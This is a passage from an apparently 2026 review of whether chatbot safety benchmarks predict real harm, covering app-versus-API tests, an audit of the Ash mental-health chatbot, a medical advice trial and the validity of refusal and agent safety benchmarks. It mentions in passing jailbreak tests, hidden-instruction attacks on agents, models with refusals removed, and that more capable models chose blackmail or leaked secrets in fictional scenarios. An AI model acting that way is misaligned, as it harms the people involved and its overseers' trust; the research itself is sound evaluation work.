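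The largest difference was in suggestions of outside help, which GPT-4o made 40 times as often in the app as through the API. A ratio that large usually means the smaller number is close to zero, so a few more suggestions through the API would have reduced it considerably. The two assistants' ratings of individual behaviours agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41. But the main results were the same with either assistant's ratings, and with GPT-5's.

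Transluce's simulations used GPT-4o only through the API. If the ChatGPT app was as much safer than the API as these 14 conversations suggest, GPT-4o also reinforced delusions less often in the app than in the simulations.

The date of a test can matter even more than the route. The researchers compared their API conversations from early October 2025 with mid-August results from the creator of an earlier benchmark, who had used the same API, model names and opening prompts. GPT-4o's behaviour had barely changed, but GPT-5 had gone from about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August to roughly the reverse in October. OpenAI's own mental-health scores for GPT-5 also rose sharply between the August and October versions.

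Treating GPT-5 as a single data point would be as misleading as it is for GPT-4o, because a researcher might compare an August score with deaths in November, when users had a different version.

The researchers ran the app conversations in ChatGPT's temporary chats, which don't draw on earlier conversations, so that one test wouldn't affect the next. This left out the product's memory, which they suspect makes chatbots more likely to reinforce delusions. If they are right, the app results understate the risk to people who return to the same delusion over many conversations.

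### Whether the apps are safer

Transluce had better access than either group because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special permission to study how their consumer apps differ from their APIs. Transluce concludes that models are not generally safer in the app, other than through resource banners, which show crisis information alongside the conversation.

This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that six of the seven systems were more sycophantic in the app, and with the result for GPT-5 in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. It conflicts with the result for GPT-4o, but Transluce couldn't test that model in its app, so both results could be right. Perhaps OpenAI relied more on the app's filters and instructions for GPT-4o and trained safer behaviour into later models, or perhaps 14 conversations per condition were too few. People outside OpenAI can't easily check because GPT-4o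 is no longer in the app.

The exception for banners is a large one. Anthropic told Axios that it has invested in classifiers that automatically detect signs of a crisis and bring up support in real time. A benchmark that ignores such banners, as VERA-MH does, might fail the chatbot for never mentioning a crisis line, even if a banner displayed one. Companies' classifiers differ, so including the banners could change the ranking as well as the scores. It would still be unclear how many people call the number on a banner.

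"Not generally safer" also describes an overall tendency, which can hide differences between companies. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, found such differences when they tried to get chatbots to produce several kinds of harmful content, with 60 attempts on each API and each app. Through the API, ChatGPT and Gemini each produced it in 62% of attempts. In the apps, ChatGPT did so in 38% of attempts and Gemini in 67%. Two chatbots that look equally safe through their APIs can therefore differ quite a lot in the apps that people use.

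But ChatGPT's advantage may not come from its safeguards. The app mostly served a smaller model than the one Steel and colleagues had tested through the API, and sometimes a more powerful one, so they can't separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the model. The effect of safeguards is clearer in Meta AI, which had no public API at the time. It complied only 5% of the time because a classifier blocked harmful requests before the model could answer. A test of the model alone would leave out the classifier, which provides most of the protection.

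As with SIM-VAIL, results from adversarial tests may not apply to people in distress. But none of these comparisons supports the assumption that the app is at least as safe as an API test suggests.

### Ash in tests and in use

An app test still uses invented users. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared test results with real conversations. They studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the paper's six authors work.

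Ash's conversational model should detect when a user may be at risk and offer crisis resources, such as a helpline number. A separate classifier scans the user's messages for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If it finds them, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the model's next few replies more closely.

The researchers first ran Ash's model and several general-purpose models on four published test sets. Two were too easy, since all the models responded safely nearly every time. A third measured how directly models answer questions about suicide, but Stamatis and colleagues don't consider directness alone a measure of safety. The fourth has 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance use. Ash's model gave a potentially harmful reply 6.2% of the time, compared with 18% to 52% for the general-purpose models.

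They then examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. They found three in which a user brought up self-harm and received no crisis resources. That is 0.015% of the conversations, about 400 times lower than the 6.2% on the test.

The two numbers can both be right despite the large gap. The test prompts are hard by design, and the failure rate depends heavily on which prompts the test designer chooses. When the researchers followed up each self-harm prompt with an innocent-sounding reason for asking, the share of harmful replies from Ash's model rose from 0.4% to 10%. Real users rarely phrase things in the way most likely to produce a harmful reply.

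Conversations about suicide and self-harm are also rare, even in a mental-health app, whereas every prompt in the test set is about a dangerous subject. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations and found that 6 of them, or 1%, involved suicide or self-harm. A chatbot that failed in 6% of such conversations would fail in only 0.06% of all conversations.

Stamatis and colleagues tested the model without the classifier, the banner or the closer monitoring that help protect users of the deployed product. In the real conversations, the classifier missed 80 cases that clinicians later confirmed as involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model offered crisis resources in 77 of them and failed to do so in 3, or 3.8%. The failure rate for the product as a whole was lower, because the classifier had already dealt with many other cases.

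The layers also complement each other in ways that a fixed set of prompts would probably not reveal. One user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the model decoded them and offered crisis resources.

Finally, a failure on the test is a harmful reply, whereas a failure in the audit is a reply without crisis resources. A reply that gave dangerous information along with a helpline number would fail the test but pass the audit, and Transluce found that newer models' replies increasingly include both. So the factor of 400 reflects both the difference between test and use and the different definitions of failure.

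### What the 0.38% is a percentage of

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate in real use of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that a judge model flagged as possibly involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers ran the judge on each conversation four times. For September, they counted a conversation as flagged if at least one run flagged it, which gave 576. That produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so for December the researchers required at least three of the four runs to flag a conversation, which gave 224.

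The classifier had already caught 456 of the 800. Clinicians read the other 344, decided that 264 of them involved no suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and confirmed the remaining 80. The same three failures give very different rates depending on what they are divided by:

| Denominator | Conversations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Flagged by the judge model | 800 | 0.38% |
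| Flagged, without those the clinicians cleared | 536 | 0.56% |
| Confirmed cases that the classifier missed | 80 | 3.8% |

Comparing Ash's record with a benchmark about people at risk requires the share of at-risk conversations that went wrong. The 0.38% figure is too low because at least 264 of the 800 conversations were false alarms. Removing them gives 0.56%. Clinicians didn't check the 456 conversations that the classifier had caught. Some of those were probably false alarms too, and removing them would raise the rate further. The 3.8% figure is too high because it leaves out every case that the classifier handled correctly.

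There may also be more than three failures, because no clinician read the conversations the judge model overlooked unless they were in the random sample of 600. In that sample, the judge caught all six relevant conversations, and the users in all six received crisis resources. This is encouraging, but six is a small number. If Ash failed 40% of users at risk, it would still succeed six times in a row about 5% of the time.

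The researchers calculate from the same sample that Ash failed in at most 0.50% of all conversations. They describe this as similar in size to the 0.38%, but the two rates have different denominators. A 0.50% failure rate across all 20,000 conversations would mean 100 failures rather than three. The random sample suggests that only about 200 of the 20,000 conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so 100 failures would be half of them. There is no sign that Ash did anywhere near that badly, but the 0.38% is a lower bound on how often it failed people at risk, and the upper bound is very loose.

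The 20,000 conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research. They may trust the app more than other users do, or be in less distress. The transcripts are also private, for good reason, so outside researchers can't repeat the analysis. An independent check would be especially valuable because most of the authors work for the company that sells Ash.

None of the three failures is a harm outcome. In one, a user used an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash talked a user through an urge to self-harm without offering resources, and the user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away. This is a failure by the audit's definition, though the user seems to have been better off. A conversation in which the user received a helpline number would count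 as a success even if the user attempted suicide that night. The study didn't follow users after their conversations ended, so it doesn't show how often either happened.

### Wrong levels and wrong rankings

A test can misstate how often chatbots fail and still rank them correctly. If every chatbot failed ten times as often on a test as in use, researchers could divide all the scores by ten, but they would first need both failure rates for a few chatbots to learn the ratio. A company can estimate the ratio from its own users' conversations. OpenAI tries to avoid the problem by basing its forecasts on real conversations from production traffic.

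The Ash study is evidence that test results can misstate a chatbot's level of harm, but it can't show whether they rank chatbots correctly, because the researchers audited real conversations with only one chatbot. Ash did better than the general-purpose models on the 30 prompts, but those models also ran without the instructions and safeguards of their own apps. Stamatis and colleagues leave to future work whether people in distress are safer with Ash than with ChatGPT.

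Rescaling can't correct a wrong ranking, because any formula that gives higher predictions for higher scores keeps the chatbots in the same order. On the sycophancy test, for example, subtracting 11.9 points from every API score makes the average match the app average. But it still leaves two systems in the wrong order, predicting an app score of 56% for GPT 5.3 Instant, which actually scored 71%, and 61% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 44%.

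Errors like these also make it harder to detect a link with harm. Across the seven systems, API and app scores on the sycophancy test correlate at about 0.5. Suppose sycophancy in the app correlated at 0.7 with harm per user, and the API score was related to harm only through what happens in the app. The expected correlation between the API score and harm would then be 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A study would need about 62 chatbots to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, compared with about 14 if it used the app scores.

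Testing the apps directly would avoid this loss. Wang and colleagues have released the program they used to do it, but they warn that companies' terms of service may restrict automated testing of their websites.

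## Medical benchmarks and what people did with chatbot advice

Even a test of the app itself records only what the chatbot writes, but harm also depends on what people do with its replies. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how well three models handled medical cases on their own and how well people handled the same cases with the models' help.

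### The trial

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 British adults read one or two of ten short medical scenarios and imagined having the symptoms. The conditions ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

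The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

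| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| A relevant condition came up in conversations with participants | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a rate of roughly 47%. All four groups chose the right course of action about equally often, in 43% of cases overall.

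The drop from 95% to 34% probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, so a longer answer had more chances to be right. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model may well name more. The course of action is a fairer comparison because participants and models each picked one of five options. On that measure, the models alone averaged 56%, about 13 points higher than the people using them.

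The course of action people choose is also more closely tied to harm than whether they can name the condition. Someone who calls an ambulance for a brain bleed without knowing what it is will do better than someone who names it correctly and stays at home. The chatbots made no detectable difference to people's choice of action compared with a web search. But the control group was better at naming the most serious conditions, which could matter when a patient has to explain the problem to someone else.

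### Where the information was lost

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations on average, 26 points less than when they had the full scenario. Participants' final answers included one at least 34 points less often than the conversations did. More than half of the total drop therefore happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the chatbot could suggest. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other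 to lie down in a dark room.

Participants then had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants gave in their answers, 39% were right, which is little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

These figures give a rough idea of how much a better model could help. A relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations, and at most 34.5% of answers included one, so participants used about half of the useful suggestions. A chatbot that always asked the right questions might mention a relevant condition 95% of the time. If participants still used only half of those suggestions, about 48% of their answers would be right, which is roughly what the control group managed without a chatbot. More medical knowledge would help even less, because the models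 already had nearly all that these scenarios required.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two common kinds of benchmark would have predicted these results. One was MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams, from which they took 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans. But their scores on the questions relevant to a scenario were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did on that scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

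This is weaker evidence against exam questions than it seems. Some topics had very few questions, with only 6 on tinnitus and 10 on brain bleeds. With 6 questions, a single answer changes the score by 17 percentage points, and such noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The comparison is also mainly between scenarios, so it tests whether people get better results on gallstones, for example, when their chatbot knows more about gallstones. Three models are too few to test whether people get better results from chatbots with higher overall exam scores.

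In the other check, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. The simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 61% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57% of the time. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

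If simulated patients were a good substitute for real people, real people would do about 10 points better on a scenario where simulated patients did 10 points better, a slope of 1. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, and only GPT-4o's was clearly above zero (0.33, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.58). For naming conditions, they were between -0.17 and -0.01. All six intervals are well below 1, although most are wide enough to include a weak relation. The mental-health benchmarks also rely on simulated users and may have the same problem, but their simulations used different instructions and nobody has compared them with real people in the same way.

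### What the trial can and can't show

Participants didn't choose their chatbot, so the groups should have been similar in age, health knowledge and everything else. Every group worked on the same scenarios, and the researchers recorded an answer for each one. Differences in popularity, users and reporting can distort a correlation between benchmark scores and lawsuits, but they can't explain why the people who used chatbots in this study named fewer relevant conditions. The chatbots caused that difference, at least for these models and scenarios.

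Only three models can be compared to see whether better benchmark scores go with better results for users, however many people took part. Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions on its own and Command R+ was the worst, yet a relevant condition came up most often in conversations with Command R+. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so even this reversal could be due to chance.

The trial's participants weren't ill. They each received £2.25 to imagine having the symptoms described in a written scenario. Real patients can notice things that a scenario leaves out, but they may also be frightened or in pain, so they could do better or worse. The trial also measured decisions rather than health outcomes. Someone who wrongly decides to stay at home may die overnight, or may call a doctor the next day and recover fully.

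Trials with real patients are possible. Basu's *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* comments on one in which Tao and colleagues randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use or not use a chatbot that took their medical history before they saw a specialist. This setting is much safer than one where people decide alone at home whether to call an ambulance, because a doctor sees every patient afterwards.

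### Newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are several generations old, and today's models have more knowledge and better reasoning. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users will benefit.

The closest thing to a repeat of the trial is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. Its 6,360 participants each judged one of 48 medical cases, first without help and then with either DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers also tested several models and 33 doctors on the same cases. The study ended in July 2025, but its registration doesn't include any results.

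A smaller trial had a very different result from the British one. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students' top diagnosis was right 77.5% of the time with a language model's help and 32.4% without it. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can judge the answers, both of which the British participants had trouble with. But the cases were also harder. One was a rare blood vessel disease that none of the 34 students in the control group identified, so there was more room for a model to help than there is with a common cold. The two trials are compatible if chatbots mainly help people who need little help, or if they mainly help with rare diseases.

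Other studies of newer models don't involve real users, but they do test whether the way a case is presented matters. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between the tidy cases in benchmarks and the unsorted worries people bring to a chatbot. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models and resident physicians had up to 20 turns to question the same simulated patient in each of 60 difficult cases. The physicians asked fewer questions but reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases, compared with 27% for the models. One model stopped after about five turns and was right in only a quarter of cases. These patients were simulated too, so the percentages may not carry over to real ones, but the result suggests that some 2026 models are still poor at gathering the information needed for a diagnosis.

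By contrast, the chatbots in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) received all the information they needed in one message, typically more than 500 words long. They underestimated the urgency of 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, and 97% of their mistakes were overestimates of urgency. Few people in distress write such a complete account. In the British trial, about half of the first messages were incomplete even though participants had the full scenario in front of them. Weilnhammer and colleagues call for tests in which the chatbot has to ask for the information.

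A benchmark can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. One study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical product, often underestimated how urgent a case was. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) then tested five newer models in two formats. The models judged urgency correctly 63.6% of the time with exam-style instructions, and 70.1% of the time when the messages read like a patient's and the models could answer freely. The size of this difference is uncertain because the test used only 17 scenarios.

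### What medical benchmarks leave out

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria. They found that 45% did not build safety or fairness into their design, and 34% measured only one thing, such as accuracy. They also found that 88% did nothing about contamination, where a model has seen the test questions during training and can score well from memory. They blame convenience, since exam questions are much easier to obtain than records of clinical work. They also cite earlier research in which benchmark scores correlated poorly with performance in real clinical situations.

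A language model scored the benchmarks first, and three researchers then corrected its scoring using only public documents. A benchmark would therefore have lost points if its developers had checked something without writing it down. The percentages reflect how well the benchmarks are documented as much as how good they are, but an undocumented check is of little use to someone deciding whether to trust a benchmark score.

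### NOHARM and general benchmarks

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) avoided several of these problems. The researchers started from 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Across these cases, physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much harm would result from taking an inappropriate one or omitting an appropriate one. The researchers recorded which actions 31 models recommended. A model's safety score falls with the number and severity of its errors, and scores ranged from 46% to 70%.

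These safety scores correlated only moderately with general benchmarks, at 0.61 for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.64 for LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. They had no significant correlation with MedQA, the medical exam benchmark. The general scores came from public leaderboards, which may not list all 31 models, and Wu and colleagues do not state how many models each correlation includes. With all 31, the 95% confidence interval around 0.61 would run from 0.33 to 0.79. With 11, the fewest models for which 0.61 is statistically significant, it would run from 0.02 to 0.89.

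Even a perfect correlation here would only link scores on one test to scores on another. NOHARM measures the harm physicians expect if a doctor followed the advice, and nobody tracked what happened to patients. The benchmark also tests advice to doctors, who write more precise questions than most patients and can reject a bad answer.

NOHARM shows how much a safety ranking depends on which errors are counted and how. About 77% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. A benchmark that counted only dangerous recommendations would miss most of the severe errors and might give a high score to a model that recommends very little. Wu and colleagues included an imaginary model that only ever reassures the patient. It made 29 severe errors, so by that count it was safer than the two worst real models, which made 40 each. But if researchers count the patients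 at risk instead, it was more dangerous than any real model, because it made severe errors in about 29% of the cases and no real model did so in more than 22%.

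## Whether safety benchmarks measure the same thing

NOHARM and MedQA both test medical advice or knowledge, yet their scores had no significant correlation. Scores on two "safety" benchmarks can also be uncorrelated. If the benchmarks rank chatbots in different orders, at most one of them can match the ranking by harm. So if a researcher finds that scores on one safety benchmark predict deaths, the finding may apply only to that benchmark, and another might have given the opposite result.

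### Convergent and discriminant validity

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether tests measure the same thing. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different properties. A new thermometer, for example, should agree closely with other thermometers and less closely with a barometer. Kearns applies the idea to maths benchmarks. If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should agree to some degree.

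Two tests can agree for reasons unrelated to the property they are meant to measure, so agreement alone doesn't show that they measure it. For example, handwritten history and physics exams may rank pupils similarly because both reward fast writing. Campbell and Fiske therefore compared several properties, each measured by several methods, in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts their approach to 56 AI benchmarks by comparing how the benchmarks rank the same models.

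In this invented example, benchmarks A and B each test whether models help with fraud and whether they help to violate people's privacy. The numbers are correlations between model rankings:

| | A: fraud | A: privacy | B: fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: privacy | 0.70 | | |
| B: fraud | 0.80 | 0.45 | |
| B: privacy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

A and B largely agree on which models help with fraud, with a correlation of 0.80 between their rankings. The fraud and privacy rankings correlate at 0.70 within A and 0.65 within B. Some of the correlation within each benchmark may come from how it scores answers. For example, if A's judge model tends to mark long answers as unsafe, models that write long answers will score badly on both fraud and privacy in A.

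Fraud passes the test because A and B's fraud rankings correlate at 0.80, above the 0.675 for different harms within the same benchmark. Privacy fails because their privacy rankings correlate at only 0.30, so the two benchmarks seem to define privacy differently.

### Five benchmarks with their prompts and judges exchanged

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran this test on five real benchmarks of harmful requests. All five take their categories from AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect them to agree. The researchers separated each benchmark into its prompts and scoring method, which includes the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for calling an answer unsafe. They then tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations of prompts and scoring method.

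| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
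| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The first four categories pass, but only by tiny margins, the largest of which is for fraud. With 13 models, a single correlation of 0.842 has a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.95, so another set of models could easily reverse the result. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the analysis exploratory.

Malware and illegal activity fail by similarly small margins, but for a different reason than privacy. The benchmarks produce similar rankings of how well models refuse to help with malware (0.782). Those rankings aren't distinct from the benchmarks' other rankings, probably because a model that helps with malware will help with most other things too. On privacy, political campaigning and hate, each benchmark ranks the models differently. A study of whether privacy scores predict privacy harms could therefore get a different answer with each benchmark.

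Even the high correlations may overstate how closely the benchmarks agree. Three of the 13 models are "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse, and two of these were always among the four least safe. Extreme models can raise a correlation considerably, as chatbot E did in the invented example with five chatbots.

Swapping the scoring methods changed the results more than swapping the prompts. A model's rate of unsafe answers typically varied by 15.5 percentage points (one standard deviation) between scoring methods and by 9.9 points between sets of prompts. This is only suggestive, since the scoring method mattered more for just 8 of the 13 models. ForbiddenQuestions had the most extreme scoring method, which counts almost any answer as unsafe. It rated 97% of the answers to its own prompts unsafe, while JailbreakBench's method, which requires specific harmful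 details, rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe.

The models' rankings also changed between comparisons. Gemma 2 was among the three safest models every time, but the rank of a model fine-tuned for finance varied across nine of the 13 positions.

None of these categories is specifically about suicidal or delusional users. Syco-bench comes closer, with four sycophancy tests that measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, adopts the user's opinions, prefers ideas presented as the user's, and plays along with delusions. Scores on the four tests are only weakly related across models. Someone studying whether sycophancy leads to psychotic episodes would probably choose the delusion test, but a different "sycophancy score" could give a different answer.

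### Ceiling effects and HarmBench

HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into its overall score, and four of them test whether models refuse harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues asked whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the results of 81 models.

Only one of the four benchmarks could be examined in detail, because almost every model passed almost every item on the other three. Mean pass rates on those three, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest, were between 0.92 and 0.94. A benchmark with this ceiling effect may still distinguish weaker models, but it barely distinguishes today's. It also shrinks the differences between models' average scores. If two models differ by 20 points on one of HELM Safety's five benchmarks and score the same on the rest, their overall scores differ by only 4 points.

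The remaining benchmark, HarmBench, had a mean pass rate of 0.67. Stewart and colleagues analysed it with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In one of its simpler forms, the probability that model i passes item j is:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models with different tendencies. If HarmBench measures one tendency, one θ per model should be enough to predict which items that model passes.

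The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted several versions of the formula to the rest, and checked how well each version predicted the hidden results. The best version with one θ gave the actual result an average probability of 72% (geometric mean). A version with three gave 77%, using separate θs for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The improvement appeared in all five random splits of the data, so HarmBench doesn't measure just one tendency.

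Much of the problem seems to come from the copyright items, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. Whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, so these items are weak evidence of how it treats a dangerous request. With them removed, separating direct from embedded requests still improved every prediction, but raised the average probability only from about 75% to 76%. One score for the remaining items may be good enough for a rough ranking of how readily models refuse dangerous requests.

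Scoring the three types of request together can also create misleading differences between developers. When Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated tendency to refuse, the two groups' pass rates differed on 13 items by more than chance would explain. That number fell to one when they scored each type separately, though they caution that separate scoring might hide real differences between the companies. The results depend on HELM's two judge models and on a strict rule that a response passed only if both gave it a perfect score.

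### Agent benchmarks and a score for always answering "unsafe"

Benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, disagree even more. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares twelve models on four such benchmarks. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than they would by chance.

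Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out malicious tasks, and the safest on AgentDojo, which tests whether they follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in, for example, an email. Some of the disagreement between benchmarks arises because ten of the twelve models never failed on InjecAgent, so it couldn't rank those ten. There's also no strong reason to expect an agent that refuses malicious users to be good at ignoring hidden instructions. The disagreement is a problem mainly for people who use one of these scores as a measure of overall safety.

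*Safety, or Just Capability?* examines up to 22 models on four agent benchmarks, including R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines precision, the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records it catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

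In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 score would be 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports that this is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. A mental-health benchmark would have a similar flaw if it rewarded chatbots for recommending a crisis line but included only users who needed one.

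The audit also found almost no correlation between how well its 18 models recognised safe records and how well they refused harmful tasks (rank correlation 0.02). Among the first seven models, those better at recognising safe records had seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of -0.64. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

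### Nineteen models from eight developers

The strongest agreement in the audit was between AgentHarm and a test that uses jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. Their scores correlated at 0.72 across 19 models after adjustment for general knowledge. Since both tests measure whether models comply with harmful requests, this is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that they measure the same thing, but not evidence that either predicts real-world harm.

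If the 19 models were independent, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.72 would run from about 0.4 to 0.9. But they come from only eight developers, so the researchers resampled developers instead of individual models. They recalculated the correlation for every possible draw of eight developers, with repeats allowed, using all of the chosen developers' models each time. This gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, roughly as wide as nine or ten unrelated models would give.

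Two other models had no valid AgentHarm result. If both were very safe on it, the interval would run from -0.22 to 0.90, which includes zero, or no relation. A study of benchmark scores and deaths would cover even fewer independent developers, because public records link deaths to only a few companies' chatbots.

*Measuring what Matters* is a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 53% offered some evidence of construct validity, and 35% compared their benchmark with another one for a similar property. Few of the papers were about safety (8% concerned alignment), and practice may have improved since 2024.

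### General capability as a confounder

Safety benchmarks can also agree with each other because they all measure something else, such as how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on 26 chat models. They combined twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer:

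| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | -0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | -0.67 |
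| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | -0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could raise these scores just by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

Capability confounds a comparison with deaths if it also affects how many deaths people link to each chatbot. More capable chatbots probably have more users, which would raise their death counts, but they also tend to be newer, which would lower those counts.

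Adjusting for capability can hide a real benefit, because a more capable model may save lives by being better at noticing indirect remarks about suicide. Dividing by hours of use can similarly hide a real harm.

The models in *Safetywashing* are now several generations old. *Safety, or Just Capability?* covers newer ones and finds no single pattern. On R-Judge, F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model recognised correlated at only 0.16. Whether the benchmark tracks capability can therefore depend on which score people use. The second correlation was 0.85 among the first nine models, so results from small samples need caution.

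More capable models were more likely to choose blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, but the correlation between capability and avoiding these actions weakened from -0.44 among 21 models to -0.16 when the researchers expanded the sample to 40. AgentHarm's correlation of 0.72 with the jailbreak test is harder to attribute to capability, since the researchers had already adjusted for it. But they measured capability with two knowledge tests, which may have missed skills that agents need.

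### How weighting changes a ranking

Any overall safety score also depends on how much each part counts. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, adapted 26 benchmarks to a common format and tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. They calculated how often each model avoided harmful behaviour in two ways, one giving every conversation equal weight and the other giving every benchmark equal weight. These are the results for five of the models:

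| Model | Equal weight per conversation | Rank | Equal weight per benchmark | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% | 1 | 63.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% | 2 | 58.5% | 4 |
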